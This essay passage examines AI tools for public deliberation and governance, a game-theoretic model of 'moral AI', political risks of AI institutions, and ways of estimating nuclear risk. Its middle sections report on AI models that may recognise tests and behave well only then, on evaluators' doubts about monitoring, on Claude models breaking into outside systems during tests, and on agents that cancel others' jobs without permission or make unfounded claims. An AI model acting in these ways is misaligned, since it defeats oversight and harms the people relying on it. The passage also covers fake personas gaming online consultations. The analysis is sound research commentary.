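The Habermas Machine's fairness to minorities may not carry over to large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. Summaries can also change with the order in which a model receives the comments, as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out.

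Leaving out a rare opinion could be especially harmful when the subject is a dangerous technology. If a thousand people comment on a proposed laboratory and three know that its ventilation design is faulty, a summary that perfectly covers the other 997 but omits the fault misses the most important point. The omission would barely lower the summary's average score for representativeness.

Large consultations also take a lot of time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator saves work for the organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. The paper's solution is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

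The evidence so far suggests such agents are poor substitutes. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed too readily on a problem that real groups had discussed. In a small second study, 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The gap between those who had looked for a job and those who hadn't shrank by 77%, but it shrank by only about a quarter in the simulations. If simulated groups agree too much on one kind of question and too little on another, organisers can't correct the results with a simple adjustment.

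### Fake participants and organised campaigns

Because Polis makes it easy to take part, it is also easy to cheat. By default, it recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can return as a new person. Gelauff excluded two consultations from his study because he doubted that the votes were genuine, but careful cheating would be hard to detect.

The bridging score gives only limited protection against fake participants. In the shopping-street example, 130 of the 200 people who depend on cars accept Sunday closure. Suppose an opponent creates 150 fake participants who vote like that group on everything else but reject Sunday closure. If the software puts them in the group, support there falls from 65% to 37%. The same number of fake participants could instead raise the group's apparent support for complete closure from 10% to 49%.

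Organisers can also distort the result. In Gelauff's data they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the proportion was lower in a typical consultation. Participants do not find out if their statement is rejected. Many of the rejected statements were probably confusing, since people who saw them before their removal tended to pass rather than disagree. But an organiser could also reject statements to keep an awkward proposal off the agenda.

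The political scientist David Altman thinks AI could do similar damage to referendums. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), he argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising signature collection and tailoring arguments to each voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where thousands of AI personas, posing as worried mothers and retired soldiers, help win a vote for mass deportations. His real examples include a faked recording that circulated just before Slovakia's 2023 election, which he says may have affected the result.

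Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and an early contributor to vTaiwan, is among the best-known advocates of the more hopeful view that well-designed online spaces can encourage constructive dialogue. Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* by writing that polls can give only a broad idea of what people would think of different rules for AI. Assemblies can go further, because their members have time to learn about the options and hear objections.

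Altman also wants AI to support deliberation, with watermarks on synthetic content and independent audits. But this use may spread more slowly than manipulation, because a campaign can deploy fake personas immediately and without permission, while an assembly needs a budget and an official who will listen to it.

Choosing participants by lottery is a better defence against manipulation than a browser cookie. For an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30 people who reflected the local population. An outsider could not simply add 150 supporters to the group, but a campaign could still bombard the 30 with personalised messages. Advisory panels are safer partly because campaigns have less reason to target them than panels whose decisions are binding.

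### Gathering views and changing decisions

The widest recent survey of these tools is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common tools sort comments, translate them or answer questions about how to take part. Most governments use the tools in pilots or one-off projects, and local governments are ahead of national ones in adopting them. The OECD collected the cases through desk research, so they do not show how common each use is worldwide.

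The main chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, describes many cases by the number of participants or the hours saved. It gives far fewer examples of decisions that came out differently.

| Case | What the tool did | Effect on a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 2015 | Polis mapped opinion on Uber | New rules reflected several shared points |
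| Cambridge, England, 2024 | Software analysed comments on a neighbourhood design code | Residents' answers shaped the draft principles |
| Austria, 2022 | Polis gathered about 6,000 people's reactions to a climate assembly's drafts | Contributed to advice the government was free to reject |
| Finland, 2024 | Polis mapped the views of more than 18,000 people | The OECD names none |

AI tools can save time in analysing public consultations. A British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months, according to the OECD, and officials in Cambridge estimated that software halved the time they needed to analyse comments. But saving all three months would have shortened the 13-year delay before the Montreal Protocol by less than 2%. A test of the British government's own tool in Scotland gave good results overall, though the tool had trouble identifying themes it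 had missed.

The OECD says that AI cannot repair the weak connection between consultations and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. If they are right, governments will mostly ignore any additional opinions they collect. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

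Citizens' assemblies and related events in Estonia and Poland have had similar results. *The Impact of Deliberative Participation in Central and Eastern Europe* (Averchenkova, Machani and colleagues, 2026) studied such events on climate and energy, partly through 26 interviews. The events changed how people thought about the issues and improved their ability to deliberate more than they changed policy. Those that local authorities commissioned were more closely connected to action. But deliberation is easiest to organise locally, where officials have the least power to make large changes.

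These findings are about deliberation in general, not AI tools, but they suggest that the obstacle is turning recommendations into decisions. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban the following year. The assembly had no AI mediator, but parliament had promised to respond to it and the constitution let voters make the final decision.

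Changing people's ideas could still matter in the long run, since those ideas may become law when a government changes or a crisis makes action urgent. Deliberation might leave a society with better proposals ready for the next crisis, as earlier talks did with the proposal for a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### War, weapons and dangerous research

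So far these tools have done very little to reduce the dangers that could destroy a civilisation. Their clearest use in a war was in Libya, where the United Nations held five live polls between October 2020 and January 2021 to learn what Libyans thought about the civil war and their country's future. It ran the polls on Remesh, a platform that uses AI to analyse large group discussions. The polls let mediators hear from people who were not at the negotiating table. But the two sides signed a ceasefire in the month the polling began, so the polls can hardly have contributed much to it, and the elections that negotiators planned for December 2021 never took place.

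Libyans used one of these tools to discuss the future of a single country, but rival governments seem never to have used one to settle a dispute about weapons. vTaiwan became known for helping to regulate taxis, not for addressing Taiwan's gravest danger, a war with China.

The Habermas Machine resembles a method of diplomacy that succeeded at Camp David in 1978, where American mediators wrote a draft agreement, asked Egypt and Israel separately for criticisms, and revised it more than 20 times in 13 days. An AI could produce the drafts much faster. But drafting was a small part of the time it took to reach and carry out the agreement, since Israel did not complete its withdrawal from Sinai until 1982. The agreement also depended on American aid and on observers who could check that both armies kept to it.

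The voting rule would need to change as well. A statement can win the simulated election by three votes to two, but a nuclear power that loses such a vote will refuse to sign. The designers could instead choose the draft that is most acceptable to whoever likes it least, and a rule of this kind was tested in an earlier version of the system. However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that rules that compare how strongly people feel may reward people for exaggerating their objections. Members of the public discussing the voting age may not bother to exaggerate, but professional negotiators would. They would also hesitate to reveal their real limits to software built by a company in a rival country.

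Deliberation within a single country is more promising, because citizens can press their own government to accept restraints. vTaiwan has held a consultation on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how Polis identified five opinion groups, and workshop participants then discussed the most divisive statements. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make citizens' assemblies part of international AI governance, but it is still holding workshops and designing a toolkit.

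Public control of dangerous research has an older precedent. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and asked a panel of local residents to study the risks. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra precautions, and the council put them into law in February 1977. The process took less than a year and used no software. The law applied only within the city, so it covered Harvard and MIT but not laboratories in neighboring towns.

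## Institutions that run on value-aligned AI

With deliberation tools, officials and diplomats still have to carry out whatever people agree on. AI could also do some of that work, for example by checking that both sides keep to a treaty or by refusing to help anyone make a weapon. If an institution that used AI in this way were value-aligned, r in the three-rate model could rise much faster than new laws alone would allow, but otherwise whoever controlled the AI would gain a great deal of power.

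### Work that AI could do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification roughly as giving each party to an agreement more confidence that the others are keeping to it, typically by detecting violations. Inspectors have to see enough to detect a violation, but not so much that the host refuses to let them in. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up its SS-20 missiles but not its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile bases.

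An AI inspector might do something similar with documents. A government could let a program read every purchase order at a laboratory, on condition that it report only "compliant" or "suspicious" and that both sides then erase it. Human inspectors can't be made to forget what they have read. But both sides would need to trust the program, which is harder than trusting a neutron detector. Experts from either country can test a detector against an objective standard, while there is no equivalent test that reveals an AI's harmful behaviour before it happens.

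Better detection also doesn't force anyone to act. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a country they suspect, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Stronger evidence would make a demand easier to justify, but a government might still keep quiet to avoid offending an ally.

AI could also bargain. Twenty governments form 190 pairs, and AI agents could look for deals between all of them at once. They might also help when negotiators hide what they would accept. Suppose one country would accept any limit on missiles above 800, and its rival would accept any limit below 1,000. If both secretly told a neutral AI their real positions, it could propose 900. But the first country could get a higher limit by claiming that it needed at least 950. If the rival also falsely claimed that it could accept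 no more than 850, the AI would find no deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can completely avoid this problem when a buyer and a seller each have private information. So a cleverer mediator can't remove the problem, although it could help by checking some of the claims.

Institutions might also use AI to make promises. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites work by Moshe Tennenholtz on players who submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. A program might cooperate if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can do better by submitting a different one. People can't make promises like this because they can't read each other's minds. Governments might not be able to make them with modern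 AI either, because nobody can yet read a large neural network and be sure what it will do.

AI could enforce rules more evenly than officials, who get tired and may favor their friends, but it would enforce bad rules just as evenly. From 2015 the Australian government used a program known as Robodebt to find people who had received too much welfare. The program divided each person's yearly income equally across 26 fortnights. A student who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, so the program would bill her for money she was entitled to. Robodebt unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but an AI system could make the same kind of mistake just as quickly.

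Finally, AI could refuse to help with terrible plans. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, machines carried out far more requests to cheat than human helpers did. If developers corrected this, every copy of a model would refuse, including any that a dictator or terrorist used. But the refusals would have to be extremely reliable. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests and an attacker can try 1,000 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's document, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months.

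### Developers' rules as an early institution

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave, and enforce them through training, filters and bans on users. Ao and Wu compare the rules of four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic combine some rules that nobody outside the company can change with others that customers can adjust. Google always blocks certain core harms in its Gemini models but lets developers loosen the filters for others, such as hate speech. xAI emphasizes user control more, within legal and safety limits.

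An AI company can change the rules for its models much faster than states can change a treaty. OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which sets out such rules, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. If OpenAI discovers a new way people could misuse its models, it can add a rule against it without waiting for 44 named states to ratify the change.

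The public has had some influence on these rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. About half of the ideas in the resulting set overlapped with Anthropic's existing rules. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and about five months later it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. That was quick, but the company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt, and participants could not make it adopt the rest.

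A company that can improve its rules within months can weaken them just as quickly. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to slowing down or stopping unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that the latest version abandons these commitments. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a promise that the company can drop when it becomes expensive does little to protect outsiders. A treaty would be harder to escape, though it would take longer to write.

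### A model of AI that cannot cheat

Ao and Wu ask what would happen if people could choose between an AI that held them to a moral rule and one that did not. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player either cooperates or defects (takes advantage of the other), and the table gives the first player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
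| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Selfish players care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get an extra benefit, b = 3, when both players cooperate, perhaps because they value being part of something fair. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting. But they can't tell which strangers are selfish.

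If a conditional cooperator thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth q(R + b) + (1 − q)S to her, and defecting is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is at least as good when q is at least

κ = (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With these numbers, κ (kappa) is 1/(3 + 3 − 5 + 1), or 0.5. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, even the kindest of them has no good reason to trust a stranger, so everybody defects and earns 1.

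Ao and Wu then let each player choose between an unconstrained AI and a "moral AI", which cannot defect. Players see each other's choice before they act. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so she cooperates as well. People can thus show that they are safe to deal with by choosing a moral AI, even if others don't know their motives.

Cooperators start to use a moral AI at a much lower threshold than κ. Suppose nobody else has one. A conditional cooperator who chooses a moral AI gains 5 when she meets another cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 when she meets a selfish player (0 instead of 1), so it is worth choosing if cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population. In general, the threshold is (P − S)/(R + b − S).

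If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, for example, the formulas imply that 70% of them will use the moral AI. The effect on encounters is as follows:

| Outcome | Without moral AI | With moral AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 0% | 15% |
| One exploits the other | 0% | 34% |
| Both defect | 100% | 52% |

The figures in the last column are rounded. Conditional cooperators now earn 1.31 on average, not counting the extra benefit b, and selfish players earn 2.12. Both groups earn more than before, but selfish players gain more because they can exploit anyone whose AI cannot defect.

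Ao and Wu assume that preferences which bring higher earnings slowly become more common, as they might if people imitated the successful. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls. When it reaches 25%, only 40% of them still use the moral AI, and as it approaches a sixth, use of the moral AI falls to zero. Everybody then defects again, but there are fewer conditional cooperators than at the start. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because everybody would have earned the same.

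Flaws in the moral AI can make this erosion milder or worse. If players can identify each other's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful, and cooperators stop using it when their share falls to a third. If everyone can identify it but it fails to bind its user 10% of the time, it is more attractive to its users, and cooperators keep using it until their share falls to about 15.5%.

Letting people refuse partners can stop the erosion. Ao and Wu let players walk away after seeing the other's AI, for a payoff worse than mutual cooperation but better than being exploited. In one possible outcome, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone then earns 3, and selfishness has no advantage. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members worked in a similar way.

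This outcome depends on what people expect of each other, and the erosion can continue if they don't expect refusal. If walking away is worth 0.5, some outcomes favour the selfish when cooperators make up only between a twelfth and a sixth of the population. In that range, nobody would use the moral AI if people had no right to refuse. Refusal is also of little help against violence, since a country that refuses to trade with a dangerous neighbour is still within range of its missiles.

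Ao and Wu offer no data, and the players in their model never meet the same person again, build a reputation or go to court. Real businesses do all three, which should protect cooperators. Ao and Wu also don't estimate how many years the erosion would take. If preferences changed as slowly as cooperation with strangers has changed in America, a society would have decades to notice and change the rules. It could, for instance, require everyone to use a moral AI, but somebody would need the power to enforce that.

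### Whether the AI is fit for the job

Ao and Wu define their moral AI as unable to defect, but real developers have to show that a model will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was unlikely. Among other things, it claimed that the models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment in all kinds of situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. Claude, the AI being assessed, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

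In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

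METR's main reason for reassurance is that models aren't capable enough to do great harm. This is poor support for giving AI an important role in government, because a model with such limited abilities probably couldn't run a treaty either. The reassurance also gets weaker as models improve.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it didn't ask for any redactions. Anthropic did redact key evidence from a separate report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions. Even so, few governments would accept an arms treaty that let the inspected country edit the inspectors' findings.

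There have also been real failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models may have misunderstood their situation rather than meant any harm. But officials also get false information, so an AI that enforces rules would need to notice when what it has been told doesn't fit the facts.

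Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three cases, but it missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. People can't check that many by hand, so supervising AI on this scale will probably require other AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught models to pass the tests.

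Well-behaved AI agents can still do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings tested.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams of agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't achieved 7%. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on some other companies' models were more active, but they cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial.

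In another setting, AI assistants arranged shared meals and trips. A single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as teams of agents did. An AI judge found that in more than half of the trials with Claude teams, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person.

Clear rules closed much of the gap between the teams and the single agent, and sometimes all of it, which weakens the case these results seem to make for putting one AI in charge. In a setting where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's usual 84%. In the computing experiment, adding an agent to lead the team, with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, let teams of four and eight beat the single agent. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, nobody may be in a position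 to appoint a leader or write the rules when strangers' agents meet by chance, and the same is often true when governments deal with each other.

### What could go wrong politically

An AI that did its job perfectly could still lock in current values. Human institutions change partly because the people in them retire, die or lose faith in what they are doing. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals almost indefinitely, because it can keep exact copies of itself and use them to correct any drift. Moral progress has also depended on people who broke the law. If incorruptible machines that most slave owners would have considered well aligned had enforced American property law in 1850, nobody could have helped a slave escape to Canada.

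Lock-in could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so it should be counted alongside the disasters that AI institutions are supposed to prevent. If these institutions cut the yearly chance of other catastrophes from 0.1% to 0.02% but added a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, they would raise the total risk from 0.1% to 0.12% a year.

AI could also concentrate power among very few people by replacing the human helpers who might refuse an order. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader with an AI army and civil service would face such resistance only if the AI itself refused. Whoever trained the AI could remove its willingness to refuse, or secretly make it loyal to one person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the risk from misalignment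 deliberately built into an AI is low, but citizens shouldn't have to take a company's word for this. Amodei himself, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, calls "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy in a free society.

Preventing attacks by individuals, as in Bostrom's proposal for extremely effective policing, could require watching everybody. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens and couldn't read or listen to everything. AI would remove that limit, but false alarms would still be a problem. If one person in a million plans mass murder, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. A system that correctly identified 99% of the guilty and 99% of the innocent would catch about 7,900 of them and wrongly accuse 80 million others. Even if the police cleared most of the innocent, people might stop saying anything that could attract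 attention, including criticism that leads to reform.

People might lose control of their institutions without a coup or secret police, a danger that Jan Kulveit and others called gradual disempowerment in 2025. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over people's work, institutions need them less and have less reason to listen to them. Each step may look sensible. A minister who follows good AI advice will usually do better than one who doesn't, so voters may prefer her, and in time no minister will understand the policy well enough to overrule the advice. This could happen even if the AI followed every instruction, because fewer and fewer instructions would come from people who understood what they were asking for.

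### Keeping control

An institution can avoid depending on a single AI by having several decide by majority vote. If three systems each make the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. But if the systems learned from similar data and fail on the same cases, using three gives almost no protection.

Similar AI systems can also get in each other's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that others might follow a tip about the route, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In a mixed group of 15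 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

Even arbitrary differences between agents can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread out their requests to complete as many of eight jobs as possible. With one model, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6 jobs to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.1. Another model made the same choice whatever number it received. Random numbers can stop agents from all making the same choice, but correcting a moral error they share would require systems with different developers, training and rules.

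Rights of appeal would protect individuals, as long as somebody used the results to correct the system. Australia's appeals tribunal found Robodebt's method unlawful in individual cases from 2017. The government accepted those rulings without publicity and continued to use the method on everyone else for more than two years. An appeals body for AI decisions would therefore need the power to suspend a rule for everybody once it had found the same fault in several cases. Its members should also be able to decide cases without relying on the AI that made the original decision.

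Expiry dates make it harder for a rule to survive through inertia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave some new surveillance powers an expiry date. Supporters had to argue for renewal every few years, but they usually won, and some of the powers lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date would be an even weaker check if the AI under review were also advising the legislature, particularly if it were sycophantic or had a stake in the outcome.

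Delegating a job to an AI is reversible only if somebody still knows how to do the job. A housing office could have its staff decide a random tenth of cases without the AI's help, which would preserve their skills and show where their decisions differed from the AI's. This would cost money every year, and a council that needed to cut spending would be tempted to stop.

Reversibility conflicts with one of the main reasons to use AI. A moral AI is useful in Ao and Wu's model because its user cannot change her mind, and a government would get little reassurance from a treaty system that its rival could switch off overnight. But a promise doesn't have to be unbreakable. With the payoffs in the table, Ao and Wu's result still holds if the moral AI fails to bind its user up to nearly a third of the time. A treaty could also require notice before withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does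 with its three-month period. Three months' notice would help against a programme that takes years to build a bomb, but would help much less if a country could retrain its AI in a week.

### Who decides what counts as aligned

The people an institution governs may disagree about values, even after careful thought. At present, developers mostly decide what their models will refuse, within the law, though governments may dispute that arrangement. Early in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War over limits on the military use of its models, including for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human control. Anthropic thought it was protecting people from misuse of power, while the department thought an elected government, not a private supplier, should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Both positions had some merit, but the public had not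 been consulted by either side.

People would agree more easily on a short list of prohibitions than on a complete set of values. More than 99% of people would presumably want AI to refuse to help release a plague, whatever they think about taxes or religion. A short list also leaves more room for moral change, because people can keep arguing about everything that isn't on it.

But even a short list of prohibitions would be hard to apply to states. A rule that no AI may help to kill a million people would stop it from helping with nuclear retaliation, which nuclear powers rely on to deter attack. They would probably demand an exception for themselves. The other 180 or so countries might reasonably object that this exempted the states with the most destructive capability, and their citizens would have no vote in the countries where the main AI companies are based. The 1968 Non-Proliferation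 Treaty resolved the same difficulty by treating five states differently from the rest. Nearly all the others signed it, though many still resent the bargain.

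## What would count as evidence

By December 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. Surgeons have a simple rule for judging how reassuring such a record is. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind doctors that an operation may be unsafe even if nobody has died from it yet. If a disaster has not happened in n attempts, and n is above 30, the record rules out (at 95% confidence) only risks above about 3/n per attempt.

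With a 3.7% risk every year (three divided by 81), there would still be about a 5% chance of 81 quiet years. A risk that high would make an attack within the next century about 98% likely, so ruling out anything higher is little comfort. Lower risks are hard to tell apart. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% if the annual risk is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the smaller risk. Lowering the upper limit on the annual risk to 0.1% would take 3,000 quiet years, far longer than the extra century needed for Clauset's test of the long peace.

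The rule wrongly assumes that the risk is constant and that the years are independent. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. The 3.7% limit therefore applies to the average past risk, and the record would look the same if the risk had doubled last year.

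Because there are no attacks to count, estimates also depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Someone who starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely should now estimate it at 1.2%. Another standard starting point that statisticians also regard as neutral gives 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever other information is available rather than starting as if there were none.

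### Nobody left to record the worst

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often some disasters happen, because those disasters would leave nobody to count them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) similarly points out that all observers find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is.

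Suppose that in each period there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. A period then has a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 50% chance of no eruption. Survivors would typically find eruptions in 5 out of every 55 past periods, or 9%. If they took that as the true rate, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

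Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If eruptions happened in half of all periods, life would have about a 1 in 156,000 chance of lasting 20 periods. If they happened in 9% of periods, the chance would be 18%. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. He imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She could safely estimate the eruption rate from Earth's records, and a human with the same records has no reason to reach a different answer. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject his claim that people should trust a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people ever live.

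His argument seems right, but the dispute matters little for nuclear weapons. Most nuclear attacks would leave plenty of people to record them, so their absence since 1945 is ordinary evidence, though weak because 81 years is a short time. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which by the rule of three puts the natural risk of extinction below about 0.0015% a year, but that record doesn't measure the risk from weapons invented in the last century.

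### Near misses

Near misses can reveal a danger before the first disaster. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. That one crash took Concorde from the safest airliner to the most dangerous, measured by crashes per flight. But its tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen that the first two steps towards a crash were common.

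Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear war and estimates the risk at about 1% a year. The weak point is judging how close each crisis came to war. The Cuban missile crisis was the only one of its severity in the 66 years he considers. President Kennedy put the chance of war then at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put the nuclear risk at one in 100. Crises of that kind would add about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points to the annual risk on Kennedy's figures, but only 0.015 on Bundy's.

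Historians disagree even about single incidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing.

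Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents since nuclear weapons became part of the Second World War, but decline to rate how close each came to nuclear war because experts disagree too much. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* argues that many came quite close. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, argues that none since 1945 did.

Counting near misses is no easier. The US military has long said it has had no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but the journalist Eric Schlosser says in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) that the official list leaves out key events. A rising count may only mean that governments have become more open. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post, reports that industries have between 100 and 3,000 near misses for every accident. Applying those ratios to the 60 incidents would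 give a yearly risk of 0.03% to 0.8%.

Near misses are more useful for finding out what to fix, but Americans didn't learn about the Soviet nuclear torpedo until about forty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Another approach is to ask people who study the danger. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. These are about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Such forecasts take a long time to test. In 2005, experts in another survey gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but they had given that outcome an 80% chance, so it is only weak evidence that their estimate was too high.

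### Leading indicators

Outcomes will not show in time whether moral and institutional change is winning the race against destructive capability, so people need leading indicators, which are measurements that change before any catastrophe happens. Each part of the race has at least one such indicator.

| Indicator | Who measures it now | How well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of able actors | Active Site, AI companies and government institutes test skills | Fairly well for a few tasks, but nobody counts the people |
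| Time from warning to enforced rule | Historians, afterwards | Roughly, and mostly for dangers that did get a rule |
| Compliance under pressure | Inspectors, for nuclear and chemical treaties | Well at declared sites, poorly at secret ones, and hardly at all for biological weapons |
| Durability of changed judgements | Psychologists and opinion pollsters | Over decades for whole populations, but only weeks or months for AI advice |
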